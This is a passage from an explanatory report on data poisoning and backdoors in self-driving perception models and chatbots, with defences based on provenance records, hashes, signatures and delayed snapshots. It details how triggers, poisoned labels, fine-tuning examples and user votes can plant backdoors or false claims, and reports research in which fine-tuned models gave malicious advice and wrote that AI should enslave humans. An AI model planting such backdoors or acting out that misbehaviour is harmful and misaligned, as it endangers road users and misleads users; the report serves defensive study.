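Suppose a car stops tracking a pedestrian after its detector misses them in five consecutive frames, and that misses are independent. If the detector misses 10% of the time, the probability of missing the pedestrian in any given five frames in a row is $0.1^5 = 0.00001$. If a trigger makes it miss 95% of the time, the probability is $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. The trigger makes a miss in any one frame 9.5 times as likely, but makes losing track of the pedestrian over five frames about 77,000 times as likely.

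Other kinds of smoothing can make a planted error more reliable. If the car uses the majority result from five frames, the chance of a random error falls from 10% for a single frame to about 0.9%. The chance of a planted error rises from 95% to 99.9%, because a strong trigger causes the error in most of the frames where it is visible.

These calculations treat the frames as independent, but they are not. Low sun can spoil five frames together, so the real probability of five honest misses is between 0.00001 and 0.1. A trigger's effects also cluster, because it may work in every frame once the car is close enough and in none before that. If frames tend to fail together, the probability of five planted misses is higher than 0.77, up to a limit of 0.95. The gap between honest and planted errors is therefore smaller than the simple figures suggest, but five misses are still more likely when the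 error is planted.

Making the tracker wait longer before it drops an undetected object reduces the risk only slowly. It would have to wait about 90 frames to bring the probability of an unbroken run of misses caused by the poisoning below 1%. At ten frames a second, that is nine seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 125 metres. A tracker that waited that long would also keep reporting pedestrians who had left the road.

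Smoothing across frames protects better against a weak trigger than a strong one. If the 57% that Liao and colleagues measured with real cones were the chance of failure in each frame, and frames failed independently, five failures in a row would happen about 6% of the time. To get past a tracker, an attacker therefore needs a trigger that works from many distances and angles, which tests on separate photographs do not establish.

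Some triggers work better the longer they last. The attack succeeded in 86.2% of clips when the yellow rider appeared in all four frames given to the world model, and in 64.8% in a broader test that included clips where the rider appeared only part of the time. The manoeuvres of Chen and colleagues exist only as a sequence, so a filter that removes isolated odd frames would miss them.

Chen and colleagues tried smoothing the cars' recorded paths before training, which blurs the manoeuvre. This cut failed journeys from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the planted action was sudden braking, but every journey still failed when it was a left turn. They suggest this is because a turn involves a more complex combination of speed and steering. A developer who had tested the defence only on braking would have greatly overestimated how well it works.

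### From a wrong output to a crash

A wrong output causes harm only if it comes at a bad moment. Kalra and colleagues tested this by letting the attacker show the red square in only 100 frames of each race. When they chose the frames at random, the average score fell from 833 to 795, because accelerating is often harmless. They then chose frames in which the model was almost certain about some action other than accelerating, as it might be in a sharp bend. The average score fell to about −4,700, though it varied greatly between races. With a less visible trigger, a patch of random noise, choosing frames this way reduced the score from 858 to 577.

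The attacker had to read the model's probabilities throughout the race to pick those frames, which an outsider could hardly do with a car on the road. But even without access to the model, an outsider can see that a sharp bend or a busy crossing leaves few safe choices. An attacker who can choose where to put a trigger could therefore do much more harm than the average over random positions suggests.

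Failure can mean different things, even in a simulator. Chen and colleagues counted any journey that did not reach its destination safely as a failure, and between 53% and 100% of journeys failed when the planted action was sudden braking. Braking hard on an empty road may hurt nobody, but it can count as a failure by this measure. In the BadDreamer experiment, Shuai and colleagues counted a failure when the planned path continued forward although the car should have yielded, and they did not measure collisions.

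Evasion research gives some evidence that perception errors can change how a car drives. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack on lane-centring systems, which steer a car within its lane while the driver supervises. A pattern that looked like dirt on the road shifted the detected lane to the left, and the car steered left. They also describe fake signs and pedestrians, shown on electronic displays, that can cause cars to brake sharply or exceed the speed limit. A backdoor that produced the same false lane or pedestrian would presumably have the same effect, because the rest of the driving system would receive the same output from perception.

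Whether the rest of the car corrects the error depends mostly on whether it has information from outside the poisoned model. Suppose a trigger makes the camera model miss a rider 95% of the time, while a separately trained lidar model misses 2% of riders. If their errors are independent and the car brakes when either detects a rider, it will miss the rider only 1.9% of the time. Lidar measures the distance to solid objects, so a mark that causes the camera model's error need not affect the lidar model.

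If a car brakes whenever either of its two models reports an object, a backdoor in one model can make it stop on an empty road. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the most successful attack made the model label road as cars, and it worked on 98% of the targeted pixels. If the car instead braked only when both models agreed, a backdoor that made one model miss real riders would be enough to cause a collision. Developers have to decide whether braking needlessly or failing to brake is worse at each speed.

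Extra sensors also help less if a single network learns from all of them together, because a poisoned clip could teach it to disregard the lidar signal whenever the trigger appears. Liao and colleagues note that researchers have also studied backdoors in lidar perception. Agreement between sensors doesn't prove that an object is real, either. Gupta and Passerone describe an evasion attack that fools systems combining camera and lidar data by adding false lidar readings chosen to match the camera image.

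Maps are most useful for checking things that don't move. A car with an up-to-date map can identify a stop sign at a junction even if its camera model misreads the sign as a speed limit, and it can compare the lane lines it detects with the recorded ones. But the car must also be able to overrule the map, since roadworks move lanes and add temporary signs. Cones are a difficult trigger to defend against because they are common at roadworks, where there is good reason for the car to rely on its cameras over its map. Maps also can't show moving traffic, such as a rider coming the other way.

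A rule-based check on the planned path, like the one in Waymo's cars, is more likely to reject a sudden turn into a wall than a smooth path through a space that every model marks as empty. The backdoor in BadDreamer produces the second kind of path, through a space that contains a rider. To reject it, the check would need to detect the rider independently, for example from lidar data that the world model had not processed.

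A car with several separately trained perception systems, a detailed map and an independent check has several chances to catch a planted error. If a driver-assistance system steers by one camera, the driver may be the only one who can catch it. The driver can correct a gentle drift out of the lane, but may not have time to correct a sudden turn at motorway speed.

### The difficulty of getting in

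All of these experiments started with the poisoned examples already in the training set, and some used a lot of them. Liao and colleagues changed 10% of the images, about 8,800 pictures in CULane. Zhang and colleagues tried shares as low as 5%, or at most 500 of the 10,000 labelled images in BDD100K. Shuai and colleagues reached 70% success with only 744 edited frames, which appeared in 1,268 training clips. These researchers wanted to show that the attacks work and did not look for the smallest number of poisoned examples needed, so their results do not establish a number below which a system is safe.

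They also do not show how an attack scales with the size of the dataset, because none came from tests that held the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean data. Given the results for language models, a company with millions of clips would be unwise to rely on its clean data to dilute the poisoned examples.

Getting the necessary access is a bigger obstacle for an attacker than corrupting enough examples. Chen and colleagues assume a dishonest annotator who works for an outside company. Such annotators are common. They point out that two public driving datasets, nuScenes and PandaSet, credit the company Scale AI for labelling, and that the makers of BDD100K used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. But an annotator who draws boxes around vehicles could not normally rewrite a car's recorded steering or the reward, as the attack by Chen and colleagues requires.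 The lane and segmentation attacks require changing the pictures as well as the labels. An annotator with ordinary tools would have to use something already in the pictures as the trigger, and mislabel only the images that contain it.

Someone without access to the training files could stage scenes in front of a company's cars, but only some attacks can work that way. A real rider does not vanish between one frame and the next, so nobody could stage the clips used in BadDreamer. Two accomplices could overtake a recording car at the same time, but its driver would not swerve left in response unless he or she was also an accomplice. The clean-label attack of Kalra and colleagues is the closest to something an outsider could stage, since it needs only a marker that is present when drivers act correctly. The company's cars would still have to record the marker many times, and its selection programs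 would have to keep those recordings.

The danger is probably greatest where a developer fine-tunes a downloaded model on public or purchased driving data, which is the situation Shuai and colleagues assume. An attacker could poison that data through its publisher or supplier without approaching the car company. If a company trains mainly on its own recordings, insiders and labelling contractors are the more likely attackers.

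This evidence includes no confirmed poisoning of a deployed vehicle. The newer experiments used research models, and none of the three real poisoning cases listed by Vassilev and colleagues involved a vehicle. Gupta and Passerone mention a fatal crash in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot and a self-driving Uber car that hit a pedestrian in Arizona, but they cite these as signs that vision systems are unreliable, not as attacks. The lack of a known case is somewhat reassuring about crashes but much less so about models, which could contain backdoors that nobody has triggered. Even after a crash, investigators might learn from the car's logs only that it failed to detect a rider. To find out whether someone had planted that failure, they would also need the training data or a clean model for comparison.

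## Judging the risk to chatbots

Unlike driving systems, chatbots have a well-known possible case of a real poisoning attack, Microsoft's Tay. Accounts from 2016 contain plenty of evidence that users abused Tay, but much less that it learned from the abuse. Anyone judging the risk today has to rely mainly on experiments with poisoned fine-tuning data, user ratings and pre-training text.

### How much Tay learned

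Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated a 19-year-old American woman, and Microsoft said the bot would get smarter the more people talked to it. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours, by which time it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them praising Hitler.

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, published a timeline on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Members of 4chan, an anonymous web forum, started a thread about Tay at 11 a.m. and tried for hours to provoke it, with little success by Thomas's account. At about 4:50 p.m. a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever he wrote after "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan, and users began circulating screenshots of Tay repeating slurs.

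This was data poisoning only if the dictated sentences entered Tay's training and then affected what it wrote to other people. Thomas first wrote that this had happened, but he withdrew the claim after searching for later uses of the dictated text and finding none. *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, examined tens of thousands of tweets and concluded that the cause was "almost always dictation".

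BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reported the opposite, that Tay had learned hate speech and that users had taught it through the repeating game. But many of its examples show Tay repeating something on request or captioning a user's picture, and neither requires learning. Microsoft's statements don't settle the question. In one, the company described Tay as a machine learning project and said some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns". In another, in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it blamed users for abusing Tay's "commenting skills".

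The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported that many of Tay's worst tweets were copies, but it also gave examples of offensive replies that nobody had asked Tay to repeat. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Tay also insulted Caitlyn Jenner in one tweet and called her a hero in another.

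The source of these replies is unclear. Microsoft had built Tay from public data before releasing it, so the link between Hitler and atheism may have been there from the start. Thomas thought the Gervais reply looked like an ordinary mistake by a program that assembles sentences from a large body of text. Showing that users had taught Tay to say such things would require its training records, or its answers to the same questions before and after the abuse, and neither seems to be public.

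Tay might also have stored users' messages and looked them up when composing replies, which would make the abuse closer to memory poisoning. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it a search engine, but this is weak evidence, and Thomas had no access to the code.

Vassilev and colleagues call Tay the first real-world poisoning attack because Microsoft updated it in real time from its conversations. Tay quite possibly learned some of its abuse this way. But most of the abuse appears to have been Tay repeating users' words, and the public evidence does not establish that users taught it any of the rest. The identifier NISTAML.013 would apply only to whatever abuse Tay learned.

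Thomas also quotes a less famous case that looks more like poisoning. A programmer wrote on the forum Hacker News that their chatbot had turned racist within a day or two of going live. From the logs, the programmer attributed the change to one particularly abusive user. Months later, after many other conversations, the bot still occasionally made racist remarks. Nobody has verified this story, but it describes a source in the logs and a lasting change in behaviour, both of which are missing from the evidence on Tay.

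### False examples in fine-tuning data

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) reported one of the early experiments on poisoned fine-tuning data in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned T5, an openly available Google language model, on ten sets of labelled text with about 500 examples each. Half of the sets taught the model to judge whether a text was favourable, and the other half whether it was toxic. They spread between 20 and 400 poisoned examples over five of the sets. Each poisoned example was a hostile text that mentioned James Bond, an arbitrarily chosen trigger, and was labelled as positive.

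They then tested the models on 13 tasks that were not part of the training, such as detecting insults or hate speech. Given negative texts that mentioned James Bond, models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters labelled nearly all of them as positive. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not change. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled more than twice as many of the James Bond texts as a model with 770 million parameters. Training for longer also made the attack more effective.

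The most important result for a defender is that the fault spread to tasks whose data the attacker had not poisoned. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues distributed around 100 poisoned examples across 36 tasks. When they then gave the model a new kind of task with the trigger in the text, it often produced useless output, such as a single letter. A company that checks only the training data for the task it cares about could therefore miss the cause of a failure in that task.

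T5 is small and old by current standards, and much of the 2023 study concerned labels, while people mostly want chatbots to write replies. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) extended this kind of attack to open-ended answers, which have no single correct label. An attacker might want these answers to mention a brand or refuse reasonable requests. A poisoned answer can be fluent and accurate, so a reviewer who looks only for errors may accept it.

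*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later attack that poisoned only the instructions and left the responses unchanged. This suggests that a malicious customer could poison fine-tuning data even if honest employees wrote all the replies. The customer would still need to ask questions whose honest answers happened to serve the attack. Some of the attack's triggers were writing styles, such as biblical English, which a search for rare words or phrases would probably miss.

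These results, and the 50 to 90 examples that were enough to plant a simple backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, suggest that fine-tuning data needs close protection. The main obstacle for an attacker is getting the examples accepted. If a company fine-tunes its chatbot on 2,000 conversations written by 20 contractors, each contractor supplies about 100 of them. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) identifies human-annotated and open-source data as particularly exposed. A company that downloads a public dataset and trains on it without reading it gives up the one advantage of a small dataset, that people can check it.

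### Votes from users

Members of the public usually can't write example conversations for a provider, but they can often rate an answer with a thumbs up or down. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; since retitled) tests whether an attacker can do much harm with these votes, given that users don't write the answers and many other people vote. The attacker has an ordinary account and can only send prompts and vote.

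The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the answer when it is false, so the model writes the poisoned answer. If the provider later trains on these votes, the model becomes more likely to repeat the false statement. The researchers wanted to know whether it would also do so when somebody asked an ordinary question.

The researchers simulated the votes instead of casting them on a real service. The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, and 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection. One planted claim was that an invented animal called a "wag" lives in Africa. Before the attack, the model chose the false claims about invented things in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it chose them in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had added the plain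 question to each prompt. The researchers also planted false financial news and a tendency to write code with a security flaw.

| Planted content | Chosen in two-option questions | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented things | 51–65% | No effect |
| False financial news | 81% | No effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The two-option results look stronger than they are. A model guessing at random would choose the false statement half the time, so the 51% rate after the attack may mean that the model lost its preference for the true answer without coming to prefer the false one. Before the attack, the model already chose the false financial news in 34% of questions.

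The attack on facts mostly failed in open-ended answers, which are closer to what people see. Poisoning even 40% of 5,000 ratings had no effect. In a preliminary test with 5,000 of 10,000 ratings poisoned, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was much easier to plant. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the model could already write the flawed version and training only had to make it more likely to do so, whereas a new fact had to replace something the model had already learned.

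The training method mattered too. The main results came from KTO, which learns from separate positive and negative votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the researchers report figures of 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open-ended ones. These results look considerably weaker than those from KTO, though the researchers call them comparable.

The most worrying result is that, in the financial experiment, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones still produced the false answer in 73% of two-option questions. The frequency formula probably explains this, since few of the clean ratings would have concerned the same claim. A real provider might do better on popular subjects, where honest users would vote on similar answers, but on an obscure subject the attacker's votes might be the only ones. Changing one narrow preference also seems to need far fewer votes than planting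 the universal backdoor that Rando and Tramèr attempted.

One person could cast 100 votes, so the finding that a single user might affect everybody is reasonable for a provider that trains on raw votes. But providers may filter votes, limit how many they take from each account or use only a sample, and the experiments included none of these protections. The researchers also tested the first step on a newer model, GPT-5, which produced the false statement in 43% of 150 attempts. They could not train GPT-5 on the resulting votes, so this does not show that the whole attack would work on it.

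### Medical misinformation in pre-training text

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and Alyakin, 2025) describes an attack that uses no trigger and aims to make a model repeat false medical claims. The researchers used a language model to write false medical articles. They replaced some of the text in the Pile, a public text collection, with these articles and trained new models from scratch.

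In one experiment, replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with vaccine misinformation made it more likely to produce harmful medical text. This took one million tokens out of 100 billion, or about 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Reviewers who did not know which model had written each text judged harmful content to be 4.8% more common than with a clean model, a modest increase that was barely statistically significant. The attack was also less reliable than a backdoor that works almost every time, because the poisoned model still gave acceptable answers to many questions.

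The small effect makes sense, since the training data also contains a large amount of accurate text about vaccines. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common medical concepts in the Pile, while the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. By the frequency formula, it should be far easier to corrupt a model's answers about a drug that 50 documents discuss accurately than its answers about high blood pressure.

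The researchers estimated that an attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This estimate assumes that the necessary share stays the same as the dataset grows, which was not the case in the 250-document study. The assumption is probably reasonable for a common medical subject, because a larger dataset will normally contain a greater number of accurate articles about it.

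The price covers writing the articles but not getting them into the training data. Most of the medical concepts in the Pile come from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, and its archive of full articles. An attacker could not easily add 2,000 false papers to either source, but could publish false articles on ordinary web pages.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests of medical knowledge. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review, concludes that such scores cannot be the main sign that a model is safe. It recommends checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge base, as the poisoning researchers did. For medical tools that look up documents or act on a user's behalf, the review says that hidden instructions in those documents are often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data. A hospital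 that uses a chatbot to summarise patients' notes would therefore have reason to secure the notes before turning to the training data.

### From narrow corruption to broad misbehaviour

The frequency formula treats each context separately, so it predicts that bad examples about one subject will mainly affect that subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found an exception. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and received code with security flaws and no warning about them. The model then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. For example, it gave malicious advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, compared with none of the original model's.

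The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developer and users intend. The flawed code alone did not cause it. When they changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the answers contained the same flaws, but the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a user bad code.

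Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The broad misbehaviour then appeared only with the trigger. An attacker could therefore use examples about one subject to plant a backdoor that changes the model's behaviour on many others.

According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), later researchers got the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It appeared in three families of openly available models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. It also appeared when training changed only a very small add-on to the model, called a rank-1 adapter. A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse openly harmful requests, so testing only whether it refuses such requests could miss the problem.

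One explanation is that the training examples fit two rules. The model could learn to give bad advice about medicine only, or to give bad advice in general. Either rule lowers the loss on the training data, and nothing in that data penalises the general one. If the general rule needs a smaller or simpler change to the parameters, the model will tend to learn it. The success of the rank-1 adapter fits this explanation, because such an adapter can make only a very simple change. Soligo and colleagues avoided the broad effect by adding a penalty for drifting from the original model, which favours the narrow rule.

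In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers describe a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that is strong when the model processes text about morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened this pattern. When the researchers artificially increased it in a normal model, the model misbehaved. Suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced the misbehaviour. Pre-training had presumably taught the model to imitate such characters, and the bad examples made it do so more often.

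In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why the effect is strong on some questions and weak on others. They found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. The original model's activity on a question also helped predict how well the fine-tuned model would answer it. This suggests that the outcome depends partly on what the model learned before it was fine-tuned on bad examples. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no convincing case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

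These results may not apply to most poisoning attacks, because Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on only flawed answers, whereas most attackers could corrupt only part of a company's data. The experiment does not show that a hundred bad answers among ten thousand good ones would make a chatbot malicious. The closest real cases are a company that downloads a complete fine-tuning set from an untrustworthy source and one whose honest staff have collected a lot of bad code.

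Even so, emergent misalignment makes it harder to predict the damage by looking at the subject of the corrupted examples. A developer who finds flawed code in the training data has to consider the chatbot's conversations about other subjects too. The corrupted examples may not even look harmful, as the experiment with German and lists of numbers showed.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots through the open web is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that publish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. It reportedly published 3.6 million articles in 2024, although its sites attract few human readers. Some researchers therefore suspected that the articles were meant for chatbots, and called the practice "LLM grooming".

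In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of ten chatbots. It tested each chatbot on 15 false claims that the network had spread, presenting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the false claim, and 56 of the 450 linked to articles on the network's sites.

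Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a very different result in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site. In most of these cases, the chatbot warned that the source was unverified or disputed. They concluded that there was little evidence of successful grooming, and argued that chatbots cite these sites mainly on subjects where reliable sources have published little or nothing, known as data voids.

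The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between a third and 5%. NewsGuard selected claims that it knew the network had promoted, and it wrote a third of its prompts as if from a user who wanted help spreading them. This is a reasonable test of how a chatbot performs under pressure, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users receive false answers. The 5% figure also depends on the questions asked, so neither figure is a general rate.

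Neither audit shows that anyone poisoned a model's training. When a chatbot cites a web page, it has usually fetched the page while writing the answer, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model cannot have learned a claim from an article published after the training data was collected. An older article could also have been in the training data, but the citation is not evidence that it was.

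A better test would be to ask the same questions with web search turned off. If the false claims disappeared, the search was probably responsible. If they remained, the next step would be to ask an earlier version of the model, trained before the network published the claims. A difference between the two versions would still not identify the source, because the Pravda sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and social media, which the developer may have collected directly. Someone with access to the training data could at least count how many of the network's articles it contained.

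The sceptics have a good case about the citations, but their explanation doesn't rule out poisoning. A data void is also where false text would have the most influence in training. On widely reported events in Ukraine, even a large number of propaganda articles would compete with an enormous amount of other reporting. Developers also commonly filter out duplicate and low-quality pages before training, which should remove much of the output of a network that repeatedly publishes the same stories. Poisoning is therefore most likely to succeed on obscure claims, such as those about a minor official or a small town, which an auditor is also least likely to test.

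Israel, like Russia, has been linked to attempts to influence chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's October 2026 column *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake US think tank's website that published more than half a million words in nine days to make chatbots more favourable to Israel. According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, a US foreign policy think tank, an advertising firm created the site and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly $1 million through subcontracts. The column warns that once a chatbot takes in such material, the material becomes part of the model's training data and its source disappears. This can happen only if the developer later trains on the page or on conversations that quote it.

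A provider that finds its chatbot citing a site that makes a false claim can fix the immediate problem without retraining the model, by excluding the site from search results. It should also exclude the site from its next collection of training text. If the chatbot still repeats the claim with search turned off, blocking the site will not be enough, and the provider will have to look for the claim in the training data it has already used.

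## Checking where data came from and whether it was altered

To find a false claim or one dishonest annotator's labels in its training data, a developer needs to know the data's provenance, meaning where each item came from, who handled it and what they did to it. A good record of this can also reveal unauthorised changes before a model learns from them. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against, and recommend provenance and integrity checks together with access controls and data cleaning. Provenance and integrity checks don't have to recognise a poisoned example, so they can catch a subtle backdoor as easily as a crude insult, but only if it was introduced after the record began.

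### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a hash usually written as 64 characters, whatever the file's size. The same file always produces the same hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer who records the hash of a street image can recompute it a year later to check whether the file has changed. The hash does not show what changed or whether the change matters.

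An intruder who can replace the image may also be able to replace the stored hash. A digital signature is much harder to forge. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the record, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the record and the signer. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered record. However, a valid signature shows only that someone used the private key, and that person may have stolen it.

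The intruder might also delete an inconvenient entry. To expose this, developers can chain the entries together. If $r_k$ is the $k$-th entry and $H$ is the hash function, the program stores

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1},\, r_k)$$

with each entry. Because each hash depends on the one before it, altering or removing an early entry changes all the later hashes. Someone who controlled the whole record could still recompute the chain, so the developer should sign the latest hash and keep a copy where that person cannot reach it. People can then add entries but cannot secretly rewrite old ones.

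*AI Data Security* (2025) recommends a signed, append-only record of this kind. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

### The procedure

The following steps draw largely on the NSA guidance.

1. Record each item when it arrives: its source, the time of collection, the person or program that collected it, its licence and, once it has a label, who supplied the label. For a web page, the time that matters most is the moment of download, because the page may have changed since its publication.
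2. Compute a hash of everything that affects training. This includes labels, captions, ratings and sensor calibration files as well as pictures and text, and also the list of files that make up the dataset.
3. Sign the record. Ideally the supplier signs the original version, and the developer adds a signature on receiving it.
4. Save every lasting change as a new version, with a note of what changed, signed by whoever made the change. Cropping a picture counts, and so does correcting a label.
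5. Check the hashes and signatures before every training run. If a check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database, since the intruder may have changed more than one file.
6. Keep dated versions of the dataset, and note which version each model learned from.

The fourth step creates the most work, because developers process their data constantly. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how driving companies compress camera and lidar recordings to save storage. A compressed picture may look the same as the original, but it has a different hash. The record therefore has to link the two files and name the program that compressed the original. Otherwise, staff will see so many harmless mismatches that they learn to ignore all mismatches.

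Even a complete provenance record shows only which data a training run was supposed to use. Someone who controls the training program could pass every check and then load an extra file. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes supplementing the record with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a developer prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The proofs would show which batches of examples the program actually used.

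### A web picture and a driving clip

Suppose a public dataset lists a photograph of a stop sign by its web address and caption. The maintainer hashed the photograph in 2024 and published the hash in a signed list. The domain expired in 2025, and its new owner serves a picture of a speed limit sign from the same address, while the caption is still "stop sign".

When a developer downloads the picture in 2026, its hash does not match the published one, so the downloading program discards it. The signature on the list is still valid because the new owner changed only the picture. If the maintainer had published no hash, the developer would have stored the false picture and hashed it, and the checks before each training run would have shown only that it had not changed since then.

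The developer could also look up who owns the domain, but a change in the registration is weak evidence of an attack. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different files. Two of the domains they flagged still belonged to the original owners, who had let the registration lapse and re-encoded their pictures.

Suppose one of the developer's own cars uploads a clip of a junction on 3 March. An annotator labels the sign as a stop sign, a reviewer agrees, and the developer hashes and signs both the video and the label file. On 20 March, someone changes the label to "speed limit".

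If that person edited the label file directly in storage, its hash would no longer match and the next training run would stop. A developer who had hashed only the video would not detect the change. If the person instead used the annotator's account in the labelling software, the software would save a new version with a valid signature, and every check would pass. The record would show that the label had changed 17 days after its approval, and under whose account, but the change would go unnoticed unless someone read the record. Requiring a second person to approve any change to a reviewed label would ensure that someone else saw it.

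| Check | Web picture replaced by the domain's new owner | Label edited directly in storage | Label edited through a valid account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer's published hash | Catches it, if the hash predates the change | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Developer's hash of the picture or video | Misses it, because the first copy was already false | Misses it, because the video has not changed | Misses it |
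| Developer's signed hash of the label file | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it, because the new version has a valid signature |
| Comparison of dated versions | Catches it only if the developer has an earlier download | Catches it | Shows the change, which a person must then judge |

None of these checks would help if the original photograph was misleading or the annotator chose the wrong label on 3 March.

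### Published hashes and their cost

A published hash can reveal changes only to the data it was computed from. Carlini and colleagues point out that the makers of LAION-5B, a set of about five billion captioned pictures, released hashes of the web addresses and captions, which would still match if somebody replaced a picture. Two older collections of faces, FaceScrub and PubFig, came with hashes of the pictures themselves, but of the six most popular downloading programs for each collection, only one checked them.

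It also matters when a hash is computed. Carlini and colleagues had the original pictures for Conceptual Captions but had not kept the original files for LAION-400M. Hashes computed from a later download of LAION-400M would protect users against subsequent changes, but files already altered by then would pass the check.

The main drawback of this check is that it discards harmless data. Of the 3.3 million pictures that made up Conceptual Captions in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others, or replaced them with sharper copies. Enforcing the check would have discarded 1.8 million pictures, or 62% of those still online, and probably very few of them were poisoned. It could also leave fewer clean examples of rare situations, where poisoned examples have the most influence.

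A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or re-encodes a picture, so checking with one would keep far more of the data. The COYO-700M dataset includes such hashes. But Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker can design a poisoned picture whose perceptual hash matches the original's, so these hashes are better for recognising harmless changes than for stopping an attacker.

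The simplest solution is to distribute the pictures themselves instead of links, but storage costs, privacy and copyright often prevent this. As a compromise, the NSA guidance suggests that maintainers download the pictures on their lists again from time to time, inspect whatever has changed, and remove it or flag it for review. Inspecting the changes would take a lot of work for a list of millions of pictures.

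### Random and delayed snapshots

Hashes do not help with Wikipedia's regular copies, because a false edit made just before the copy becomes part of the official version. The remedy is to make the attacker's edit survive for longer. If the copying program visits articles in a random order over $T$ hours, and volunteers undo a bad edit after $\Delta$ hours, the chance that the copy captures a single edit is about $\Delta/T$. Carlini and colleagues put the average correction time on the English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. With the copying spread over 24 hours, the protected share is

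$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{T} = 1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 90\%$$

Copying the English Wikipedia takes nearly a day, so copying its articles in random order need not be slower. The estimate assumes that the attacker does not use a series of fake accounts to restore the edit each time a volunteer removes it.

Wikipedia could also hold each copy back for a day and apply any corrections made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the review time from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers undo from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much vandalism in the copy. The text would be slightly older, which hardly matters for training. Deciding whose late corrections to accept is harder, since an attacker could use them to delete true statements. Both methods would work less well for rarely read articles and for languages with few moderators, and neither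 would catch a false statement that looks right to the volunteers.

Published hashes and delayed copies do not suit general web crawls. For these, the NSA guidance recommends checking that sources agree, for instance by accepting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. But a group like the Pravda network already does, so a developer would need to count independent owners instead of web addresses. The rule would also discard true information about obscure subjects, which may appear on only one or two sites.

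The guidance advises organisations not to use web-crawled data if they lack the resources to check it, until there is a better way to establish trust. Taken literally, that would stop most small companies from pre-training a language model. They could build on another developer's model, but would then depend on that developer's checks.

### Limits on conversations and ratings

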